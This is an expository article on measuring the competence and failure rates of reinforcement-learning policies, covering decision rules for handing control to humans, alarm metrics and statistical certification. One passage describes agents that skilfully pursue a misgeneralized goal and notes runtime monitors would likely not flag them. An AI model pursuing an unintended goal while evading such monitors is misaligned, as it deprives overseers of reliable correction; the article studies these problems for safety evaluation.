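# Estimating the Competence of Reinforcement-Learning Policies: General Methods and Usable Safety Metrics

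## What it means for a policy to be competent enough to act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, which actions earn reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. Such policies control robots and play video games, among other things.

A policy always outputs an action, even on a road unlike any it met in training or when a broken sensor supplies its readings. That action has the same form as one on a road it handles well. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that learned models in general return a prediction for every input, including the inputs they will probably get wrong.

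Competence estimation means using limited evidence to estimate how likely a policy is to meet a stated standard in a stated setting. The estimate helps someone decide whether to let the policy act or hand the task to a person or a safer fallback. Researchers have proposed many quantities to guide this decision, from failure counts to measures of how unfamiliar an input looks. Any of these is a safety metric once people treat it as evidence about safety. Whether a given metric is good depends on what competence means, which is not obvious.

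### A truck full of doughnuts

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a self-driving truck that must carry doughnuts across a road network. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the doughnuts if it catches the truck. Roadside sensors give some information about where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who does not control the truck or know its software in detail, can let a run go ahead or cancel it.

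The state is whatever about the situation matters for what happens next, here the positions of truck and gang. The actions are to go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. After each action the truck receives a reward, a single number: −100 for each step on the road, −1,000 for being caught, +1,000 for arriving. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return. Usually later rewards count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

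return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives has a return of 400 without discounting, and about 205 with γ = 0.95. The gang moves unpredictably, so the same policy gets different returns on different days. The value of a state is the policy's average return from that state onward, and the value function gives this number for every state.

Such a reward combines lateness and theft into one number. Engineers who want to limit a harm regardless of the reward available track a separate safety cost, which might increase by one each time the gang intercepts the truck. The failure probability is then the probability that an episode misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit.

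### Competent at what, where, and by whose standard

Israelsen and colleagues define competence as the degree to which an agent can achieve outcomes that meet a standard in a given context. The agent is the software, meaning its algorithms, models and data. The context is everything the agent works in and on, including the road network, the truck's hardware, the weather and the starting positions. The outcomes are the results somebody cares about, such as delivery time or the number of damaged doughnuts. The standard is the benchmark an evaluator uses to judge those outcomes.

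The same policy can be competent by one standard and incompetent by another. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), the user sets a minimum acceptable return. A truck with a return of 400 is competent for a dispatcher who accepts anything above zero, but incompetent for one who needs 500.

Competence also depends on context. On a small map of 13 intersections, Israelsen and colleagues found that a planner searching nine moves ahead did the delivery task very well. On a map of 45 intersections, planners searching seven and ten moves ahead did far worse than one searching 25, even though they all ran ten times as many simulations per decision as on the small map. (These planners compute their policy on the spot instead of learning it in advance, but the definition covers both.) Cao, Gautam and colleagues make the general point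 in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* that performance depends on how well a robot's algorithms fit its environment and hardware.

The claim "this truck drives safely" is therefore too vague to use without limits. A usable claim might be that the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, with the roadside sensors between 0 and 30 °C. These limits define an operating domain, the range of conditions within which a policy has been shown to meet its standard.

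Israelsen and colleagues also separate *what* an agent achieves from *how* it achieves it. Arriving on time without meeting the gang is part of the what. The how covers whether the software represents the dispatcher's wishes correctly, works from a sound model of the roads and searches well enough for a route. A badly planned run still succeeds if the gang's motorcycles break down, and poor outcomes can have different causes. In one of their simulations, a policy whose computation had not converged earned a negative return on every run. A score based only on outcomes would have looked the same if the map had been too hard. The how matters in practice because more computing time would fix the unfinished policy but wouldn't help with an impossible map.

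### Three things that are easy to mistake for competence

Reinforcement learning tries to raise average return, but this average can hide how often a policy fails. Suppose one truck always takes a safe six-step route and delivers its cargo, for a return of 400. Another takes a four-step shortcut, which earns 600 on nine runs out of ten. On the tenth, the gang catches it after four steps and it loses its cargo, for a return of −1,400. Both trucks average 400. A standard that marks each return as a pass or a fail shows the difference between them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses such a standard, counting an episode as a failure if its return has not passed a success threshold by the time limit. With the threshold at zero, the first truck fails on 0% of runs and the second on 10%.

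Confidence is what a policy, or the software around it, signals about its chances of success, and it may not track competence. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) asked six open vision-language models (programs that take in images and text) to diagnose why a simulated robot had failed. Working from camera frames, the models did no better than always naming the most common cause, and their stated confidence did not indicate whether a diagnosis was right. Their apparent caution also depended partly on the order of the answers. When the option "cannot be determined" moved from last to first, refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way. These were diagnostic models, not reinforcement-learning policies, so the result is only a warning. Pathak and Krishna recommend ignoring stated confidence and using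 accuracy measured on separate test episodes, an approach that also suits reinforcement-learning policies.

The hardest distinction to draw is between competence and pursuit of the intended aim. In the standard example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped and dodged skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

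Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a skilful agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach very bad states. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere.

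In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a high average return cannot rule out that a policy has learned the wrong goal. They consider a wrong goal that calls for the same behaviour as the right one in most training levels, and assume that training finds only a policy within some tolerance of the best. They prove that if the levels where the two goals call for different behaviour are rarer than that tolerance (with returns scaled from 0 to 1), a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as near-optimal. They instead train the policy against an adversary that picks the levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In theory this removes the problem, provided the adversary can reach the levels that distinguish the goals and the reward there is correct. In their experiments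 it made the problem less frequent but did not eliminate it.

A policy that pursues the wrong goal does not necessarily look confused. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, some for one goal and some for two in sequence, and then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single desirability score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when some score crosses a threshold. If that score measured hesitation or erratic movement, the monitor would probably not raise an alarm for these agents.

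The four-part definition can handle the CoinRun agent, which is competent by the standard "reach the end of the level" but not by the standard "collect the coin". However, it reveals this failure only if the evaluator has written down the second standard and tests the agent in contexts where an agent can meet one standard without meeting the other.

### Before, during and after; the policy and the moment

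A dispatcher may want a competence estimate before, during or after a run. Before a run, the dispatcher uses evidence from past tests or simulation to decide whether to send the truck. During a run, news of a closed road may require a new estimate. After a run, the recorded events help to decide whether the software or the hardware needs an upgrade. Some methods work at only one of these times, but the method of Cao and colleagues works both before and during a task. It checks whether the assumptions behind a robot's algorithms still hold and adjusts the expected performance accordingly. They tested it in cases where the surroundings or the hardware changed halfway through the task.

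Rating a whole policy also differs from rating it in one situation. Suppose a truck fails on 2% of all runs. That average could hide a failure rate of 0.5% in clear weather, which makes up 90% of runs, and 15.5% in fog. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts success rate, a task average known only after episodes end, with a signal read at every step from two critics, which are learned estimators of value. The signal applies to the robot's current state, but it may be unreliable, whereas a success rate is based on actual outcomes.

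### When to let the policy act

Let p be the failure probability, L the loss if the policy fails, and H the cost of handing the task over. Acting has an expected cost of p × L. So the policy should act when

p × L < H, that is, when p < H / L.

Suppose a stolen load costs 200 and a human driver costs 4. The truck should then drive itself only when the probability of theft is below 4/200, or 2%. The truck in the last example has an average risk of 2%, but the decision should depend on the risk in the current weather, so it should drive itself in clear weather and not in fog.

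Suppose tests put the failure rate at 1.5%, with an upper confidence bound of 3% (the next section explains where such bounds come from). Acting would cost 3 per run at 1.5% and 6 at 3%, compared with 4 for handing over. The evidence is compatible with both rates, so the decision is open. Handing over would waste 1 per run if the true rate is 1.5%, while acting would lose 2 per run if it is 3%. Acting is defensible if 1.5% is the average of the dispatcher's beliefs about the failure rate and only the long-run average cost matters. A dispatcher who has to guarantee a failure rate under 2% cannot yet do so and needs more tests.

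The rule is a form of one that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if declining counts as 0.2 of an error, a two-way classifier should answer only when one answer has a probability above 0.8. It should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This makes competence estimation easier, because an estimate has to be accurate only near the threshold.

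The hand-over cost H should include the chance that the fallback also fails. If the human driver loses the load on 1% of runs, H is 4 + 0.01 × 200 = 6, and the threshold rises to 3%. Pathak and Krishna work through a fuller case, in which a robot can act on its own diagnosis of a failure or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks; at 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8. The break-even accuracy is about 59%. If a question costs 6, the break-even accuracy drops to 24%; if it costs 10, asking is never worthwhile. The models they tested asked about as often even when questions cost four times as much.

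Sometimes a policy must decide at every step whether to act or yield control to an expert. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark for this problem, in which a policy that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones and is penalized for yielding. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best achievable result.

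People seem to make better choices when they have a competence estimate. In a study that Israelsen and Ahmed describe, 255 paid participants each decided whether to dispatch the truck for each of 40 delivery runs. The scoring had the same form as the rule above, with a heavy penalty for approving a run that ended in capture and a light one for cancelling. Participants who saw the truck's self-assessments scored markedly higher than those who didn't, and took about as long to decide.

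### Judging probabilities and alarms

The decision rule needs a probability, which may be poorly calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the runs given a 10% chance of failure should fail. A common score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. Calibration alone doesn't identify which runs will fail. If one run in ten fails, a forecaster who says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives every run the same risk, and has a Brier score of 0.09. As Israelsen and colleagues point out, the score measures the accuracy of the forecast, not the quality of the driving. A truck that always gets caught still has a perfect score of 0 if it always predicts this with certainty.

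Many monitors give no probability, only an alarm. Take 200 runs of which 20 fail:

| | Run failed | Run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 18 |
| No alarm | 4 | 162 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that raised an alarm, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of successes that raised no alarm, 162 of 180, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy is the share of all runs the monitor classified correctly, 89%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a higher plain accuracy, 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy when failures are rare.

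Raising a monitor's sensitivity usually lowers its specificity. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar observations with a score for scattered actions. When both scores had to cross their thresholds to trigger an alarm, specificity was much higher and the monitor still caught 91% of failures. Letting either score trigger an alarm raised sensitivity and shortened the delay before an alarm, which may be better where a failure could injure someone.

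A monitor can have good figures and still not change any decision. In the table, 4 of the 166 silent runs (2.4%) failed. With a loss of 200 and a hand-over cost of 4, the threshold for handing over is a 2% chance of failure, so the dispatcher should hand over the silent runs as well as those with alarms, even if every alarm came before departure.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this gap with simulated robot arms. They saved the state of an episode at many points, then restored each one and tried out different responses, 128,340 times in all. What an alarm could achieve depended heavily on the response available. Of 66 failed episodes with one policy, 14 contained a moment from which simply carrying on had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success; with a scripted recovery move as a further option, 34 did. For the response "stop and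 start again" they derived a break-even rate of false alarms (one minus specificity):

break-even rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (average saving per failure) ÷ (average cost of a false alarm)

If one run in ten fails and averting a failure saves a quarter of what a false alarm loses, the break-even false-alarm rate is 1/9 × 1/4, or 2.8%. In the paper's experiments, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the first step would break even with false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful episodes. The real monitors passed conventional detection and timing measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but passed in none of 15 when judged by their total losses relative to never intervening. Every failure in these experiments was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. Where a failure breaks something or hurts someone, averting it is worth far more, which justifies tolerating many more false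 alarms.

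## Measuring the failure rate by testing

The most direct way to estimate competence is to run the policy many times and count the failures. Each test episode fails with some unknown probability p, and the evaluator wants to know how large p could plausibly be. This method works without looking inside the policy, on any task where someone can tell a pass from a fail. Its drawback is that it requires many episodes.

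### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the doughnut truck completes n test runs without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator chooses a small number δ, the tolerable risk of passing a truck that is too unreliable, and finds the n that brings this probability down to δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

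For p = 5% and δ = 10%, the formula gives 44.9, so 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. This means that a truck that fails on more than 5% of runs would complete 45 runs without a failure less than 10% of the time. The 90% is not the probability that this particular truck is good enough, because that also depends on how reliable such trucks usually are.

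The dispatcher in the previous section needed a failure rate under 2%. Showing this with 90% confidence takes 114 runs without a failure. Showing a rate under 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000. At 95% confidence, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/p when p, the maximum acceptable failure rate, is small, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many runs.

Strict standards require an impractical amount of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the formula, the company would need about 300 million test miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its crash rate is below one per 100 million miles. They also trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in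 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took.

Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials support only a success rate above 83.2% (the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval), so the robot could still fail about one time in six.

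### When some runs fail

Most policies fail sometimes. The standard tool for this case is a bound that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Given k failures in n episodes, it finds the failure probability at which seeing k or fewer failures would have a chance of only δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n episodes fail. The p that solves this equation is the upper bound. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation turns back into the zero-failure rule. With one failure in 77 episodes, the solution at 90% confidence is 4.96%: at that rate, the chance of no failures is 2% and the chance of exactly one is 8%.

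The bound is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual textbook shortcut approximates that distribution with a bell curve whose width comes from the observed failure rate. After three runs without a failure, the observed rate and the width are both zero, so the shortcut would give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

The dispatcher's troublesome estimate in the previous section, 1.5% with an upper bound of 3%, is what six failures in 400 runs would give at 95% confidence. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, list how many episodes it takes to certify a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence:

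| Failures seen | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 538 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The closer a policy's true failure rate is to the threshold, the more episodes it takes to show whether the rate is above or below it. Certifying that a policy fails less than 5% of the time takes relatively few episodes if it almost never fails, but may take too many to be worthwhile if it fails 4.9% of the time.

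### Certifying a policy from the outside

GS and colleagues designed their procedure for a buyer, such as a telecom operator, whose vendor keeps the policy secret. The buyer must decide whether to accept the product but can only send in observations and get back actions.

They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses the goal or if the episode's total safety cost exceeds a budget d. Their "unified reliability metric" is the share of episodes that reach the goal within that budget. They combine the two criteria because a policy can score well on one by doing badly on the other. For example, a robot that falls over immediately breaks few safety rules.

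They tested the idea on three simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In two of them, a simple robot (SafetyPointGoal) or a car (SafetyCar) must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In the third, SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot must run without speeding. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are common algorithms that maximize only reward. Their "Lagrangian" versions also penalize safety cost, with a penalty that grows while the cost stays above a limit. They ran each of the twelve policies for 10,000 episodes in each test setting, with d = 100. A policy received a certificate in a setting if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

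The overall confidence level was 90%, but an evaluator who tests many settings at 90% each will probably certify some of them wrongly. GS and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the tests. For a grid of nine settings, each test gets an error of 10%/9, or 1.1%. These are some of the results without noise:

| Task and algorithm | Goal missed | Budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Certified? |
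|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal, PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | No |
| SafetyPointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | No |
| SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Yes |
| SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | No |
| SafetyAnt, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | No |
| SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Yes |

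Only two of the twelve policies passed. PPO on SafetyPointGoal reached its goal in every episode but exceeded the safety budget in more than one in ten, which an evaluation of task success alone would have missed.

The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian would have passed on either criterion alone but failed on the two together. Its observed failure rate was 4.6%, but the certificate requires evidence that the true rate is below 5%, and 10,000 episodes were not quite enough to provide it. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. Even with the correction, about 16,000 episodes would have been enough at the same failure rate.

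### Mapping an operating domain

A test without noise is weak evidence of how a policy will perform on a robot with worn motors or a dirty camera. GS and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random errors added to the policy's observations, its actions, or both, at 0%, 5% and 10% of the normal range. The policy's operating domain is the set of noise settings in which it keeps its certificate.

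On SafetyPointGoal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy kept its certificate with 10% Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on its actions, and the bound on its failure rate was 3.4%. With 5% noise on its observations instead, it failed in 39% of episodes. A buyer can conclude that the policy tolerates imprecise motors but needs accurate sensors.

The noisy SafetyAnt runs are the strongest evidence for combining the safety and task criteria. PPO exceeded the speed budget in 97.5% of episodes without noise and in none with 5% observation noise, presumably because the noise left the ant barely able to run. The noisy version would have passed a safety-only test even though it failed the task in 86% of episodes.

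Near the threshold, chance can decide whether a policy passes. The SafetyCar policy narrowly failed without noise but passed with 5% or 10% Gaussian noise on its actions. The observed failure rates were 4.6%, 4.4% and 4.4%, and chance alone moves such a figure by about 0.2 percentage points between batches of 10,000 episodes, so these results don't show that noise makes the car safer.

The same car also passed when its actions took effect five steps late, with a bound of 4.7%, although *CORE-RL* calls it unreliable under delay in the main text. This result may be real, because PPO's budget violations on SafetyCar also fell with a five-step delay, from 19.5% to 12.4%. The delayed TRPO-Lagrangian car also earned less reward, so it may have reached fewer goals and encountered fewer hazards on the way.

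### Where the certificate is weak

The choice of safety budget affects the estimated failure rate more than any of the statistical choices. During training, the Lagrangian algorithms aimed to keep the average cost at 25, but the test counted an episode as a failure only if its cost exceeded 100. When GS and colleagues recomputed the results for other budgets, the upper bound on the failure rate for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal with small bounded perturbations (averaged over nine settings) rose from 3.3% with a budget of 100 to 47.5% with a budget of 25. A pass/fail budget also treats an episode with a cost of 101 the same as one with a cost of 1,000, so some evaluators use the cost and tail-risk metrics described in a later section.

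A second certificate, for average reward, is close to useless in these experiments. It rests on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If every return lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − δ the true average over N episodes is at least

observed average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

The formula uses the full possible range of returns, even if a policy's returns rarely come near either end. For PPO on SafetyPointGoal with 5% Gaussian action noise, the observed average was 26.45 and the guaranteed average was −273.54. The gap of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000, though the reported averages on this task all lay between 0 and 27. Narrowing the gap to 5 would take 36 million episodes.

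If an evaluator could show that returns always stay within a range of 100, the gap for the same 10,000 episodes would fall to 1.5. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also accounts for how much the observed returns vary, would give a gap of about 25 with the range left at 20,000 and a standard deviation of 10. Even a tight bound would apply only to the average return, although GS and colleagues describe theirs as the minimum reward the agent would receive.

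The experiments included only one policy per algorithm and task, trained from a single random seed. This is not a problem for a buyer assessing that particular policy. But the results cannot show that TRPO-Lagrangian is a safer algorithm than PPO-Lagrangian, since another seed could have produced a better or worse policy.

The correction for multiple tests covers only one grid of settings at a time. The car was tested on seven grids, each with its own 10% chance of error.

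The largest doubt is whether simulated noise resembles what goes wrong in deployment. On SafetyCar, GS and colleagues also rearranged the environment. With a "mild" rearrangement and no noise, the failure rate of the TRPO-Lagrangian car rose from 4.6% to 18.9%, and PPO's rose from 19.5% to 90.9%. The "hard" rearrangement did less damage to both. An evaluator who tested only action noise would have missed these failures, and no finite set of tests can establish what happens in untested conditions.

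### Independent runs and early looks

Every bound so far assumes independent episodes. A simulator can provide them by starting each episode from a fresh random state. *Physical AI* points out that trials on real robots may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run.

Repeating the same few tasks causes a similar problem. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a guarantee for the next episode on a new task requires independently drawn tasks with a single run on each. Suppose a truck always fails on 5% of road maps and never on the others. A tester who draws ten maps and runs the truck 100 times on each has a 60% chance of seeing no failures. If the tester treated those 1,000 clean runs as independent, they would certify a failure rate of 0.23%.

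Using early results to decide whether to continue can also invalidate a test. GS and colleagues suggest saving episodes by adding more only while a certificate still seems achievable, but the Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds only for a number of episodes chosen in advance. Suppose a tester passes a policy that has no failures in 45 episodes, and otherwise continues to 77 episodes and allows one failure, then to 105 and allows two, then to 132 and allows three. Each step meets the 90% standard on its own, but a policy with a true failure rate of 5% has about a 20% chance of passing at one of them, twice the intended risk.

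*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for comparisons between two policies, where researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials. Its test spreads the permitted error over the trials in advance, so the evaluator can check the results after each trial and stop when the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

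The same approach can bound the performance of a single policy. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a lower bound on a policy's true value held at all 2,000 steps in 218 of 220 runs. A buyer who wants to test adaptively should use this kind of bound.

### Getting more from few real trials

Real trials take time and wear out hardware. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), it takes about 100 trials to measure one success rate to within ten percentage points. Two main methods reduce the number of real trials needed.

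One is to record more than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies by how much of the task they complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials it multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and the old policy, and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator can therefore declare an improvement as soon as it gets there. With a stake of 0.5, eight trials in a row in which the new policy succeeds completely and the old one gets nowhere are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26.

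On more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs, this approach needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. However, it measures average progress rather than the probability of failure, so a robot that always completes 90% of the job before dropping the load gets a high score even though it never succeeds.

The other way is to let a simulator do part of the work. A simulator alone can't support a claim about the real world, because its errors may all point in the same direction. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some tests both in reality and in simulation:

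estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tests.

If the policy scores 0.80 across thousands of simulations but does 0.10 worse in reality than in simulation on the paired tests, its estimated real-world score is 0.70. Extra simulations reduce the uncertainty in the simulated score, but the uncertainty in the 0.10 gap depends on the paired tests, so beyond some point more simulation doesn't help.

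One experiment used a robot arm trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 different objects. Adding 700 simulations to 60 paired real and simulated tests narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials needed for that precision. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. In another experiment, where the correlation was close to zero, the simulations brought no benefit. Even the saving in the first experiment is modest for the work of building a simulator, and an evaluator cannot know how much simulation will help without first running some paired tests.

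### Looking for rare failures

When failures are very rare, most test episodes are uneventful and teach the evaluator little. Importance sampling makes better use of them. The evaluator deliberately starts more episodes in dangerous conditions, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this choice. If a starting condition x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, its weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and

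estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed episodes) / n.

Suppose the motorcycle gang waits outside the depot on 1% of mornings, and the truck fails on 10% of those mornings and never on others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%, so a thousand ordinary simulated runs would show about one failure. If half the runs instead start with the gang outside, about 50 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, based on about 50 failures instead of one.

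The method depends on knowing where failures are likely. If the truck also failed once on an ordinary morning, that failure would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would triple the estimate. If the evaluator had stopped testing ordinary mornings, the estimate would omit such failures without any warning. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) identifies this gap in coverage as a failure mode. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adds that a popular way of learning where to sample becomes less stable when failures occur in several separate regions.

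Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against gaps by drawing a share α of the episodes from a learned danger zone and the rest from normal conditions, so that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They use an empirical Bernstein bound because the Clopper–Pearson bound requires every outcome to be zero or one, and weighted failures can take other values.

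In a simulated braking test, where failures occupied a small region of the starting conditions, the bound from importance sampling approached the true failure rate of 0.85% much faster than the bound from ordinary sampling. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned danger zone missed some of the failures, and importance sampling gained almost nothing. After a million episodes, it gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%.

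Dangerous starting conditions are hard to find when the policy rarely fails. Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails often early in training, and these failures are already recorded. The researchers trained a neural network on the records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The predicted probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they rank dangerous starting conditions above safe ones.

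One way to find a failure is to sample many starting conditions, predict the risk of each, and run the agent from the riskiest. With this method, a simulated racing car typically crashed within 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 under random testing. Finding a failure in a humanoid agent took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The same risk predictor can also guide importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

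This method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If training removes the old failures but introduces a new kind, the search will focus on the wrong situations. Finding a crash proves that the policy can crash, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because the predictor may be wrong.

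## Forecasting success from a model or from logged data

Testing measures one policy in one set of conditions. If the dispatcher moves to a new road network or installs a new policy, the dispatcher needs another 114 clean runs. Forecasting estimates competence before the policy runs on the real task, using either a model of the task, in which the policy can easily run thousands of times, or logs of a different policy on the real task.

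### Five factors behind a forecast

Israelsen and colleagues developed a framework for forecasting from a model, which they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its journal version appeared in 2025. It assumes that the software has an explicit model of the task: the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. "Self-confidence" here means a set of scores that the software computes about its own prospects. There are five factors:

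- **Outcome assessment:** how do the outcomes that the model predicts compare with the evaluator's standard?
- **Solver quality:** how close does the policy come to one that a planner with more computing time would find?
- **Model quality:** how well does the model predict what actually happens?
- **Alignment with user intent:** do the model's states and rewards represent what the user wants?
- **Past experience:** what do earlier runs show that the model leaves out?

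Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to calculate only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. Both take the model as given, so they can be calculated entirely from simulations. The other three evaluate the model itself, which requires comparing the model with something outside it.

Assessing model quality requires records of real runs, and a truck on a new road network has none. Designing a suitable test of fit for neural network models was still an open problem. For user intent, the researchers knew of no technique that could check whether a model includes everything the user cares about. To illustrate past experience, they describe a rise in fuel prices, after which the gang might give up chases early or wait in ambush where escape is hard. Other companies' trucks may already have met these tactics, but the truck's model has no variable for them, and the framework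 has no formula yet for turning such knowledge into a score.

### Scoring the doughnut run

Outcome assessment starts with a standard, such as a return of at least zero. With the rewards from the first section, the truck meets this standard if it arrives within ten steps without being caught. The software then simulates many runs of the policy in the model and records each return. It computes two averages over all the runs:

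gain = average amount by which returns exceed the standard (zero for runs below it)

shortfall = average amount by which returns miss the standard (zero for runs above it)

In its simplest form, the score is

score = (gain − shortfall) / (gain + shortfall),

which ranges from −1, when every run misses the standard, to 1, when every run beats it.

In the first section's example, the steady truck always earned 400, while the shortcut truck earned 600 on nine runs out of ten and −1,400 on the tenth. With the standard at zero, the steady truck scores 1. The shortcut truck has a gain of 540 and a shortfall of 140, so it scores 0.59. If the dispatcher raises the standard to 500, the steady truck's score drops to −1. The shortcut truck's score drops to −0.36, although it still meets the standard on 90% of runs.

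That last result follows from the formula. Gain minus shortfall always equals the average return minus the standard, so the sign of the score shows only whether the average beats the standard. The score is therefore not a probability of success and can't be used in the rule for when to let the policy act. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different prospects can share a score. For example, a policy scores 0.5 if it has a 90% chance of beating the standard by 10 and a 10% chance of missing it by 30, or if it has a 10% chance of beating it by 270 and a 90% chance of missing it by 10.

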